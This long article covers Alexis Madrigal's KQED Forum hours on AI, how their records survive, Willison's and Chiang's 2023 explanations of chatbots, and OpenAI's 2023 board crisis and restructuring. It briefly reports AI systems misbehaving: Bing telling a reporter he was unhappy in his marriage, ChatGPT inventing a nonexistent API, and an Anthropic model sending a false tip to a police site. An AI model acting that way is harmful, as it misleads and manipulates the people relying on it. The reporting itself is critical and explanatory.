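# Alexis Madrigal's KQED Forum interviews on OpenAI and Bay Area AI companies

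## The programme, its host and the record of its AI episodes

*Forum* is a live call-in radio programme on KQED, the public radio station in San Francisco. It airs every weekday from 9 to 11 a.m. The journalist Alexis Madrigal has co-hosted it since June 2021, and in that time he has given a number of hours to artificial intelligence and to the Bay Area companies that build it. The best known are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes a rival called Claude. People in the field call such companies AI labs, meaning firms that train large AI models of their own. The hours that matter here run from March 2023, when the chatbots were new, to 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading on the stock market. (OpenAI also runs an event series under the name OpenAI Forum, which has nothing to do with KQED.)

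Each of the two hours has its own subject and guests. Madrigal normally presents the first, which KQED's *Forum with Mina Kim and Alexis Madrigal* describes as the one for Bay Area voices. Mina Kim presents the second, at 10 a.m., which several other public stations in California carry live. Listeners phone in, email, or comment on social media and Discord, an online chat platform. When Madrigal joined, KQED put the weekly audience at 246,000 on the radio and another 70,000 online or by podcast.

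Guests on the AI episodes tend to be reporters and authors, and occasionally current or former officials. For the November 2026 hour on Anthropic's share sale, KQED's *Making Sense of AI Scandals, IPOs, Network Outages and a Weird Week* lists Brian Merchant of *Wired*, Shira Ovide of *The Washington Post* and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Joe Biden on AI, but nobody from Anthropic.

### Madrigal and *Dream Machines*

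*Forum* began in 1987, and Michael Krasny, who retired in February 2021, hosted it for most of its run. Madrigal, a technology reporter, took over the 9 a.m. hour that June after a national search. According to KQED's announcement of the appointment, he covered science and energy for Wired.com from 2007 to 2010, worked as a senior editor at *The Atlantic* until 2014, and returned there in 2017 as a staff writer whose subjects included social media's intrusion on civic life. During the pandemic he co-founded the COVID Tracking Project, where about 400 people, mostly volunteers, compiled and published data on the outbreak. Both the Trump and Biden administrations used its figures. His second book, *The Pacific Circuit* (2025), is about Oakland, its container port and the effect of global trade on the city.

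Madrigal's most direct work on AI is *Dream Machines*, a KQED podcast he hosts with Robin Sloan, a novelist and early experimenter with AI language models. Sloan (2026) linked to the first episode in *Dream Machines revs up* on 14 August 2026 and called the project a miniseries. Three more episodes followed, with an economist, a musician and Jungwon Byun, who talked about AI in science. On 2 November KQED released the *Dream Machines Radio Special*, an hour of excerpts for broadcast, separate from *Forum*.

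KQED promises that its series *Dream Machines* will inform listeners "without falling into sensationalism or doom and gloom" and with "true independence from industry hype". Sloan made the same point in his own post, describing a KQED production as public conversation and "not industry capture". The funders KQED names are private donors and station members, and none is an AI company. All this is promotional copy, and most AI podcasters would probably make similar claims.

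In the first episode, KQED's *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz*, Madrigal told Newitz, a San Francisco journalist and novelist, that he found the AI boom "a little more thrilling" than the last few. He had little good to say about social media or the later companies that wanted to be Uber for everything, which he associated with the exploitation of workers. Engineers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models interested Madrigal because he had assumed that nothing could handle language so well without being conscious, and the models apparently could. He added that even the people who build them do not fully understand how they work.

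Newitz was less impressed. They replied that no single person understands Microsoft Windows either, and that perhaps the lesson is that written language was never so remarkable. They also thought this boom was more nihilistic than the dot-com boom and tied it to anti-democratic politics. Madrigal did not dispute the politics, and called the social and political backdrop much grimmer than that of the 1990s, when, he said, surveys found that people thought the world was getting better.

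In this podcast, at least, Madrigal's conversation matches his stated aim. He is openly enthusiastic about the technology as an intellectual problem and sour about much of the industry's past. It is harder to say how far this carries over to *Forum*, because a podcast between friends has no callers and no news to cover. The podcast also dates from 2026, so it is weak evidence of his attitude in a 2023 interview.

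### Working out who hosted an hour

Someone other than Madrigal may have hosted an AI episode of *Forum*, either because it aired in Kim's slot or because a guest host was filling in.

Kim's episodes are easier to mistake for Madrigal's. KQED credits Kim on *How to Parse Escalating Warnings About AI*, listed for 10 a.m. on 16 September 2026, although its subject is very close to those Madrigal usually covers. Two technology reporters, Maxwell Zeff of *Wired* and Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, were due to discuss calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for slower AI development.

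Guest hosts are harder to detect. KQED's hour-long episode *What Trump 2.0 Means for Silicon Valley* aired on 11 November 2024, six days after the presidential election. The guests were Elizabeth Dwoskin of *The Washington Post*, Kelsey Piper of Vox's Future Perfect and Jeremy Owens of MarketWatch, and the subjects included AI regulation, antitrust, social media and cryptocurrency. The host's name does not appear in the readable text of the episode page or in the podcast listing.

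The data behind each page of KQED's website includes an "authors" field with a number for each person the station credits: 11757 for Madrigal, 243 for Kim and 251 for Rachael Myrow. KQED lists the Trump hour under 251. Myrow is senior editor of the station's Silicon Valley desk and, according to her staff biography, guest hosts *Forum*. Another field records the airtime in seconds since the start of 1970. This episode's value is 1,731,348,000, or 10 a.m. in San Francisco on 11 November. Myrow was therefore apparently standing in for Kim, and Madrigal would not have hosted that hour even in a normal week.

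There is some reason to trust the credit. KQED wrote the page three days before the broadcast and edited it again in February 2025, within about three minutes of editing the pages for two other episodes under Myrow's number. It looks as if someone was tidying up her episodes, and they left her name in place.

The same fields are available for seven other technology episodes that aired between August 2024 and November 2025. Three aired at 9 a.m. and carry Madrigal's number. They covered a journalist who cloned his own voice, the antitrust case against Google, and SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The other four aired at 10 a.m. and carry Kim's or Myrow's number. Eight episodes are a small sample, but the time slot matches the host credit in all of them, so when nothing better is available, a 9 a.m. airtime is decent evidence that Madrigal hosted.

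The names on an episode page can still be misleading about who hosted. Myrow appears in the data for the SB 1047 hour too, in a field called "forumGuests", because she was a guest on Madrigal's show that day. Newer KQED pages print two names at the top without giving either person's job. *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026) lists Madrigal and Grace Won, and the November hour on Anthropic lists Madrigal and Blanca Torres. The station's staff list confirms that Won and Torres are producers. KQED usually posts these pages the day before the broadcast, so a byline shows only who was due to present, and Madrigal's name might well remain even if he fell ill overnight. When the host's identity matters a lot, someone has to listen to the recording.

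### What survives of an episode

Most *Forum* episodes have only a one-paragraph summary, a guest list and an audio file. A few have a transcript or an edited print version. These sources differ a good deal in what they can be used to prove.

Producers write the summary in advance, usually with the phrase "We'll talk about". It is good evidence of the subject and of how the programme meant to frame it, but no evidence of what anyone said. For instance, the summary of the Trump hour includes the line that "Trump is expected to take a hands-off approach to regulation". That prediction is KQED's, though a reader could easily attribute it to Piper or Dwoskin. The audio would show whether any guest agreed with it or disputed it.

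The guest list shows whom the programme invited and what job each person held at the time, which matters for people who move between newspapers, companies and government. Like the byline, it can be wrong if someone drops out at the last minute.

The audio is the full record of an episode. The recording of the Trump hour runs 55 minutes and 42 seconds, long enough to include the callers as well as the panel. But audio is slow to search, and quoting it accurately requires a correct transcription.

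Transcripts make the episodes easier to search, but they contain errors. KQED warns that a computer generated the transcript of the first *Dream Machines* episode and that it may still contain mistakes after staff review. For example, it misspells the northern California town of Arcata as "Arcada". The software also has trouble when people talk over each other, and at one point it attributes the word "San" to Madrigal and "Franciscan" to Sloan. That error is harmless, but a similar one in the middle of an argument could lead someone quoting the transcript to attribute a guest's opinion to the host.

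KQED also publishes some *Forum* interviews as articles. *What Is the Nerd Reich*, from April 2025, presents the journalist Gil Duran's views on technology billionaires in politics, taken from an interview by Kim and "edited for brevity and clarity". The editors sorted Duran's answers under headings and dropped the questions. An article like this is a fair source for a guest's views, but it doesn't show how the host pressed a point or what a caller objected to.

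Many of the guests have written at length about the labs, but their books and articles can't reliably fill gaps in the record of an episode. A passage from a guest's book may well match what the guest said on air, though nobody can know without audio or a transcript. Guests do change their minds, or soften a claim when a caller with experience of the subject is on the line.

### Ask Forum

KQED has used generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound, on the episodes that discuss it. Lowell Robinson, the station's senior producer of voice and AI, described this work in a 2024 Current article, *How KQED is enriching its ‘Forum’ archive with generative AI*. Staff had tried using generative AI to suggest headlines and write image descriptions for blind readers, and they used commercial AI services to transcribe interviews. They were also testing AI summaries for bias and lack of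 clarity.

The project most relevant to the archive is Ask Forum, an assistant that runs on the programme's Discord server. KQED started the server in 2023, and a year later it had more than 1,500 members, about 300 of them regulars, according to New Public's *Platform*. One of Ask Forum's two jobs is search. A listener asks, for example, when Rachel Maddow was on or whether there have been shows about camping, and a large language model helps match the question to past episodes. If the system changes the listener's search terms to find a match, it is supposed to disclose the change.

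The second job is answering questions about what people said in an interview, and its design is more cautious. Language models produce likely text, which is sometimes false. Engineers call this a hallucination, and here it might be a guest who never appeared or a topic that never came up. To guard against this, KQED has the model work primarily from the transcript of the interview in question, so the service covers only the select interviews that have transcripts.

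Robinson wrote that this ensures accurate answers, which is too strong. A model that works from a transcript is less likely to invent things, but it can still misread the text, and it will repeat the transcription software's errors. He reported no test of how often either happens. He also did not name the company whose model KQED was using, which might interest listeners to a programme about AI companies. Ask Forum sounds useful for finding an episode, but it is a less direct source for what Madrigal or a guest said, because its answers depend on both the transcription and the model's reading of it.

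### Some terms from the interviews

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. KQED offered a looser one when the journalist Kevin Roose discussed his book *The AGI Chronicles* on the programme in October 2026. In its version, ordinary AI can find a recipe, summarise a contract or explain how a car works, while AGI can write its own recipe, draft the contract and drive the car. The chatbots of 2023 already met part of this definition, because they could write a recipe. When a guest predicts AGI by some date, it helps to know which definition the guest is using.

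Two other terms describe who controls a lab. Under nonprofit control, a charity's board has the final say over the business. OpenAI took billions of dollars from Microsoft on these terms, and the software developer Simon Willison said in late 2023 that the nonprofit "stayed in complete control", with a charter and an independent board. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A charity's board, by contrast, is supposed to put its mission first and can, at least on paper, overrule the investors. OpenAI's board tried something close to that in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman.

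## March 2023: what the new chatbots were

Madrigal's AI programmes begin on Thursday 2 March 2023, with a panel on ChatGPT and its new rival from Microsoft. KQED's *How to Wrap Our Heads Around These New Shockingly Fluent Chatbots* (2023) lists three guests: Simon Willison, an independent software developer; Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer; and Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes technology companies. Willison's blog post of the same title (2023) names Madrigal as the host. The post is dated Friday 3 March, but its 4:59 a.m. timestamp is hours before Madrigal's programme begins, and Willison was writing about a show he had already done. His longer account, *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* (2023), puts the broadcast on a Thursday.

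ChatGPT was three months old. Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and it had alarmed several people who tried it. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* had published a long conversation in which Bing said that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. *Forum*'s producers noticed a post about Bing on Willison's blog. Willison, who had never done live radio, stepped out of a data journalism conference in Nashville to join the panel over Zoom.

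KQED framed the hour around the idea that people "struggle to imagine anything that could master our language without tremendous intelligence", which raises the question of what they should make of a machine that writes fluently about anything. Madrigal was still interested in much the same question in 2026, on *Dream Machines*.

Willison published the fullest written account of the broadcast. He transcribed four of his own answers with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, tidied them up, and added two callers' questions. He chose the answers himself, but he included one he regretted, in which he used an idiom that is offensive to Native Americans. He did not quote Chiang or Leibowicz, so their positions here come from their other work.

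### Predicting the next word

About five minutes into the programme, Willison told listeners that predicting text is all a language model can do. The model takes the words so far, adds one that is statistically likely to come next, and repeats. His example was Roose's conversation with Bing, an episode he called "one of the most monumental software bugs of all time". Bing had written "You're married, but you're not happy", then repeated the sentence with "satisfied" and again with "in love". "No human being would talk like that," Willison said, but each sentence was very likely to follow the one before. The conversation was by then about a failing marriage, and Bing kept producing text on that subject.

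That explanation accounts well for the repetition, but less well for how a conversation with a search engine first turned to Roose's marriage. In the answer he transcribed, Willison said only that Roose had managed to get himself into that situation.

Asked later how he had come to understand the models, Willison described training small ones on his laptop. He trained one on the complete works of Shakespeare, and it produced text full of "thee" that looked right until he read a whole sentence. He trained another on about 20 years of his blog, and it produced nonsense in his tone of voice. He said ChatGPT was exactly the same thing, except that OpenAI had trained it for months on terabytes of text, while he had trained his for 15 minutes on a few megabytes.

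Willison's small models produced only nonsense, while ChatGPT could summarise an article, so his laptop experiments help explain the mechanism but are a poor guide to what it can do at full scale. He told listeners that models seem to improve little with size up to some point and then suddenly gain abilities, and that he had the impression researchers did not fully understand why. He had read that morning that someone had Bing playing chess, with about nine in ten of its moves legal. Nobody had expected the models to write good computer code either.

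"Exactly the same thing" also leaves out a stage of training, which Willison described in writing eleven days after the broadcast. With a model trained only to continue text, a user has to phrase a request as the opening of a document, such as "Here is a poem about pandas:". OpenAI therefore had people write good sample answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained the model further on the results. After this step, called instruction tuning, a user can ask for a poem about pandas directly.

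### Why the answers can be false

One caller had lost trust in ChatGPT for programming after it answered a coding question with an API that did not exist. (An API is the set of commands one piece of software uses to interact with another.) Willison agreed that this happens often but defended it, saying that writers avoid clichés, but "in programming, cliches are your friend". He designs APIs himself, and a good one is consistent, so a command that ChatGPT invents because it fits the pattern may be one he should build.

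The answer is clever but not much help to the caller, who needed a command that already worked. It does show why the falsehoods are so fluent. The same process produces both invented and real commands, and both look right because they fit the pattern. In an article nine days after the programme, Willison wrote that the technology makes things up as easily as it repeats facts and gives the user no way to tell which is which. On air, he advised listeners to spend a lot of time playing with the chatbots, because they are "deceptively difficult to use" and came with very little guidance.

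Another caller asked, "Are human beings not also statistically created language models?" Willison said he was no neurologist, but he thought a very small part of the brain might work a little like a language model, since people anticipate the next word as they talk. He said cognition involved far more than that. He called artificial general intelligence mythical and said it would take "a heck of a lot more than just a language model". Developers would need to add other models that could tell truth from fiction, plan and reason logically.

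### Chiang's blurry JPEG

Chiang had addressed the same question three weeks earlier in an essay for *The New Yorker*. KQED named the essay in his guest listing, so it probably came up on air, but this report takes his argument from the written version.

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) opens with a photocopier error. In 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three measured 14.13. The machine had scanned the plan and compressed the image to save space. Lossless compression allows the original to be restored exactly, but the copier used lossy compression, which discards detail and restores an approximation. It stored a single copy of any patches that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as alike. The wrong numbers were printed clearly, so the builders had less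 reason to suspect them than if they had been smudged.

Chiang then imagined someone who is about to lose internet access forever and wants to keep all the text on the Web on a server with one per cent of the space needed. A program could store the statistical regularities of the text instead of the words. It could never return an exact quotation, but it could answer questions with the gist, in grammatical sentences. He argued that ChatGPT is roughly such a program. He compared its hallucinations to the copier's room labels and argued that they should surprise nobody if 99 per cent of the original is gone.

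Arithmetic can illustrate this view. If a program has to store a huge file of worked sums in very little space and keeps only rough patterns, it should do well on short sums and worse on long ones, and its mistakes should look plausible. For example, a program that adds each column but never carries the 1 would give 24,567 + 31,825 as 55,382 instead of 56,392. The wrong answer has the right length and three of its five digits are correct, so a reader in a hurry might accept it. A program that had worked out the rules of addition would get every sum right, including those not in the file.

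Chiang reported that GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, behaved like the first program. Its arithmetic was almost always right with two-digit numbers but right only about 10 per cent of the time with five-digit ones, and its errors suggested that it was not carrying. The Web is full of explanations of carrying, but GPT-3 had evidently not used them. He concluded that it had a superficial approximation of arithmetic and that its college-level essays were probably no deeper. He thought the essays impress people because ChatGPT paraphrases, which makes it seem like a student who has understood the lesson. If it returned exact quotations, it would seem like a slightly better search engine.

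Willison (2023), in a post linking to the essay, called the analogy brilliant, but he and Chiang disagreed about what chatbots were good for. Chiang ended by asking how much use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. He also advised writers against starting from a chatbot's draft, because they often discover what they think by finding the words themselves. Willison was using the tools every day, and had just used ChatGPT to learn enough of an unfamiliar programming language to finish a project in under an hour. Both could be right, since a programmer who wants working code doesn't need to discover original ideas by writing it.

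### The reply to the compression argument

Chiang supplied much of the best reply himself. Since 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a cash prize for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia without loss. The zip format reduces it to about 300 megabytes, and the record when Chiang wrote was 115. Hutter believes that the greatest compression comes from understanding the text. If a program contains the rule that force equals mass times acceleration, it can drop many words from the physics pages and reconstruct them later. Similarly, the most compact way to store a long file of sums is probably as a calculator program.

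If that is right, calling a model a compressed copy of the Web does not show that it understands nothing, because compressing text far enough might require learning the rules behind it. Chiang accepted this reasoning and based his case on GPT-3's failure to carry the 1 in addition. A later model that adds long numbers reliably would pass his test. The analogy also fits only part of ChatGPT's training, since the examples and rankings that OpenAI's workers supplied were not copied from the Web.

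Chiang could answer that a system can get sums right without understanding them. At an event in Seattle that November, according to GeekWire, he said of AI systems, "I feel confident that they're not thinking." But this is a different argument from the one about compression, and arithmetic scores could not settle it.

The second test in Chiang's essay is whether models can write text as good as the text they learned from. If they ever did, he said, the JPEG analogy would no longer apply, and he suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. Resaving a JPEG repeatedly makes it worse, so he expected OpenAI to keep chatbot text out of the training data for its next model, GPT-4.

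A partial counterexample appeared on 13 March. Researchers at Stanford took the smallest version of LLaMA, a language model from Facebook's parent company, Meta, and trained it further on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, all for less than $600. Willison reported that the result, Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model in early comparisons. Text generated by one model had clearly improved another. But this falls short of what Chiang had in mind, because LLaMA had first learned from ordinary text, and Alpaca was imitating a stronger model without surpassing it.

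### How the claims have aged

The claims about mathematics have aged worst. Willison told listeners that a chatbot given mathematical puzzles would "fail miserably", and Chiang based his case on elementary sums. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years called the proof's construction completely new. It is hard to see such a proof as a blurry copy of anything on the Web. Willison was right about code, and his warning that chatbots make things up still applies. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that one of Anthropic's smaller models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia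 police site on unsolved murders, though a single incident doesn't show how often such things happen. His remark about general intelligence is harder to judge, because it depends on how much developers can add to a language model before it counts as something more.

### Leibowicz and the labelling of machine-made media

KQED introduced Leibowicz as a policy expert working on ethics guidelines for AI. According to Tech Policy Press' contributor profile *Claire Leibowicz*, she led the development of the Partnership on AI's framework of responsible practices for synthetic media, which means images, sound and video that software has generated or altered. Three days after *Forum*, she was a guest on Tech Policy Press' podcast *Mitigating the Ethical and Legal Risks of Synthetic Media and Generative AI* (2023). Neither KQED's summary nor Willison's account of the *Forum* interview includes her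 view of what disclosure should require.

Disclosure can mean a label that the audience sees or a hidden marker that software can read. Either is easier to attach to a video file than to a paragraph, because anyone can copy the words without the label. Disclosure helps people who might mistake a fake photograph for a real one, but it doesn't make a chatbot's answers true, and a label wouldn't have solved the problems that came up in this hour. Roose and the caller with the imaginary API both knew they were talking to a chatbot.

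It also depends on somebody being willing to apply the label. Meta had released LLaMA to researchers under strict terms, but within days someone posted a link to an unofficial download. On 11 March Willison described running it on his own laptop, using free software that shrank the smallest version to four gigabytes. He wrote that companies such as OpenAI had previously had some limited control over how people used the best models, but that they had lost it over anyone with a copy at home. He expected spam, romance scams and disinformation to follow, and people who produce those have no reason to label their work. But he was also excited, because he thought the technology "too important to be entirely controlled by a small group of companies".

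## Who controls OpenAI: the 2023 firing and the restructuring

In November 2023, eight months after the *Forum* hour on chatbots, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and reinstated him within five days. No KQED page for a *Forum* hour on the firing has been found, so it is unclear whether Madrigal covered it.

The closest *Forum* hour on record is KQED's *TechEquity's Catherine Bracy On What Venture Capital is Doing to our Economy*. Bracy runs TechEquity, an Oakland organisation that wants a fairer technology industry. KQED booked her to discuss her 2025 book *World Eaters*, in which she argues that venture capitalists' demand for fast growth has ruined companies and distorted whole industries, from food delivery to housing. KQED's summary doesn't mention OpenAI, and the page lists no host, so Madrigal may not have hosted it. Bracy became a prominent critic of OpenAI's restructuring that year,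 but her surviving arguments about it are in print and on another podcast.

KQED's *Inside Elon Musk and Sam Altman's Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) is a podcast episode separate from *Forum*, though it features Rachael Myrow, one of *Forum*'s guest hosts, and could be mistaken for a *Forum* episode. Most of KQED's surviving coverage of this subject comes from its news desk, and it can't show what Madrigal or his callers thought of the story.

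### A charity with a business inside it

KQED's *How OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama*, a news article from the week Altman returned, traced the crisis to how the founders and their successors had built the company. Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that did not need to make money for investors. The lab lost its most important backer in 2018 when Musk, who says he contributed $50 million, left the board. KQED reported that the lab's leaders were also learning how much computing power advanced models need and how expensive it is.

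OpenAI responded in 2019 by creating a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit. In Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, the hosts of the podcast *Capitalisn't* explained that an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. One host, the economist Luigi Zingales, thought this was hardly a limit: "A hundred times is pretty damn large." Research and product staff moved to the subsidiary, which could pay them partly in equity, but the nonprofit kept the final vote.

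In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat. Four votes made a majority, so Sutskever and the three outside members could remove Altman without asking him, the investors or the staff.

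### Five days in November

The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it and that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. It gave no example. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, resigned that day. Several others resigned over the following days, according to Marketplace's *Why OpenAI's board fired CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

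By Monday, Microsoft had hired Altman to run a new research unit, Brand (2023) said on the Los Angeles station KCRW in *Silicon Valley is in upheaval as OpenAI fires founder Sam Altman*. Microsoft also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offers unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

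The board gave way on Tuesday night, and Altman returned as chief executive. According to The New York Times' *(Yet Another) Emergency Pod*, the new directors would include Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it, and Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats. KQED expected the board to grow, add someone from Microsoft and examine closely whether a charity and a business could continue to operate within one company. Microsoft did get a nonvoting seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

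No one had legally overruled the board. It could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for his replacement, and Microsoft supplied the money and computers. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the charity would still have had complete control of the company, but the company would have had almost no employees. Many employees also had a financial interest because they held equity in a business that investors valued at close to $90 billion.

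Some observers concluded that the nonprofit's mission had been for show. Willison (2023), in *I'm on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*, said the staff's readiness to join Microsoft "dents this idea of them as plucky independents". He had been Madrigal's guest that March but made this remark on a different programme. Scientific American's opinion article *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* went further and called the nonprofit "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". That seems too strong, because the signatures came after a chaotic weekend in which the directors refused to explain themselves. A board with a convincing public case might have kept more of its staff.

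### What the board had against Altman

The usual explanation at the time was a clash between safety and profit. Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, told Marketplace on 21 November that the departures came largely from the conflict between OpenAI's commercial goals and its board's safety mission. Later evidence points more to problems of trust.

Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* gave one of the fullest accounts of Altman's firing in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of him. In an interview recounted in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, she described "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" and occasions when directors felt misled. One concerned OpenAI's startup fund. Hagey told the podcast Keen On America that Altman personally owned it despite public claims to the contrary. She also reported that Altman told the board a safety panel shared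 with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner found it had approved only one.

Sutskever gave more details in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He also said that in the days after the firing, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, which he opposed. According to a summary of KQED's *OpenAI's "Hail Mary"*, a former executive at the trial the next spring called the decision to remove Altman a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate long pass.

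OpenAI's own account also attributes the firing to a breakdown of trust. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024 that the old directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached them.

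The safety and candour concerns behind the firing are hard to separate. The directors had to check that the business served the mission, and they depended on Altman for much of what they knew about the business. If he told them that a safety panel had approved something it hadn't, the complaint is about both honesty and safety. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people for *The New Yorker*. They discussed their findings in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* in April 2026, and treated the firing as key to understanding Altman's leadership. But many of the people who know most about the events of November 2023 took sides in them.

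### The attempt to separate the charity from the company

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the subsidiary, the arrangement that had allowed the firing. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares in it and run charitable work in health, education and science.

OpenAI said it was restructuring to raise money, because investors putting in sums on this scale wanted ordinary shares, without caps on their returns or an unusual structure to negotiate. When the Japanese company SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, it kept the right to cut its own contribution by $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

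But a charity can't simply hand over its assets, which must keep serving its purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general enforce that rule. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so the plan could proceed only if attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California didn't object.

Bracy and Orson Aguilar, who heads the nonprofit LatinoProsperity, helped run Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that pressed the attorneys general to intervene. In *The quest to keep OpenAI honest*, an episode of the *Decoder* podcast, they argued that OpenAI had benefited from nonprofit status while drifting from its mission. On this view, the public had a claim on the company because donors and tax exemptions had helped build it.

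OpenAI backed down on 5 May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the subsidiary, which would still become a public benefit corporation. Altman promised that the result would be the largest and most effective nonprofit in history. Specialists in charity law worried mainly that the change might be a trap, a concern reflected in the title of 80,000 Hours' interview with the nonprofit lawyer Rose Chan Loui, *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*

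The worry was about what the new corporation's legal documents would say. Under the old agreement, the nonprofit ran the subsidiary, whose duty to the mission came before any duty to make a profit. By default, a new corporation's directors must take account of shareholders. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, argued that May that the nonprofit's powers had to be written into the corporation's founding certificate. He said this would not happen by default and that powerful investors had strong reasons to resist it. In July, Aguilar and Bracy (2025) urged Bonta in *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* not to treat the reversal as the end of the matter.

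### Who can remove whom

Both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025, after OpenAI had accepted a list of conditions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The lines of authority now run as follows:

| Position | Who fills it | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the foundation | The foundation's board | The foundation's board |
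| Director of the company | The foundation | The foundation, at any time |
| Chief executive of the company | The company's board | The company's board |

Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the company, and employees and other investors about 47 per cent, but none of them appoint its directors. So the foundation could still have Altman fired by replacing any company director who refused to vote for it.

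The weak point in this arrangement is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When the deal closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the company's directors decided to release a model that put profit ahead of the mission, the foundation could remove them, but almost everyone voting on the removal would have taken part in the original decision. Jill Horwitz, a law professor who studies nonprofits, discussed the overlap in KQED's *How to Unscramble an Omelet in Silicon Valley* (2026). The attorneys general addressed it modestly by requiring that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors have no seat on the company's board.

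The attorneys general secured more concessions on safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can order changes to a model or stop its release. Its chairman, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director not on the company's board, though he may attend its meetings as an observer. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance.

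Whitmer, who had fought the original plan, had mixed views of the result. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025), recorded a week after the settlement, he said the public had suffered a "poignant loss" because the nonprofit had given up its exclusive control over any artificial general intelligence that OpenAI builds. But he thought the attorneys general had won major concessions, and that the December 2024 plan would have been far worse. He said the terms' success depends a lot on the boards.

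### Is the foundation better off?

OpenAI's best argument is the size of the foundation's stake. CalMatters' *OpenAI Just Cut a Deal With California*, a news story that KQED republished, reports that the foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, worth $130 billion, which made it one of the richest philanthropic organisations. By the spring of 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. An undiluted 26 per cent stake would be worth about $220 billion, but OpenAI has issued new shares since the deal, so the foundation's percentage has probably fallen. If the charity had refused to let the business raise money, it might have ended up with complete control of a company worth much less.

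It is harder to say whether the foundation got a fair price, because it gave up its right to the profits above the investors' caps. Suppose the early investor's $10 million stake would earn $5 billion without a cap. Under the old terms, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion. Under the new terms, the investor keeps all $5 billion, and the foundation gets whatever its own shares earn. If the stake earned only $500 million, the cap would not have applied, and the foundation would be better off with shares. The exchange looks good for the foundation if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large success, and worse if it becomes as profitable as its founders thought AGI might make it. The foundation also holds a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would recover some of what it gave up.

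The critics mainly object to who holds power, a concern that no valuation would resolve. Experts and advocates told CalMatters that the foundation controls the company in name only, that the business could end up in charge in many ways, and that important questions about the safeguards remained unanswered. They also thought the deal could renew suspicion that OpenAI was misusing its charitable tax exemptions.

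The foundation's wealth may even weaken its control, because nearly all of that wealth is OpenAI stock. If the safety committee stopped a major release and the company's value fell by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $13 billion at the October 2025 price, money it could otherwise spend on medical research or other good causes. A director might sincerely believe that letting the release go ahead was the charitable choice. The committee has the formal power to stop a model, but the value of that power depends on people being willing to use it despite such a loss.

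### Musk v. Altman

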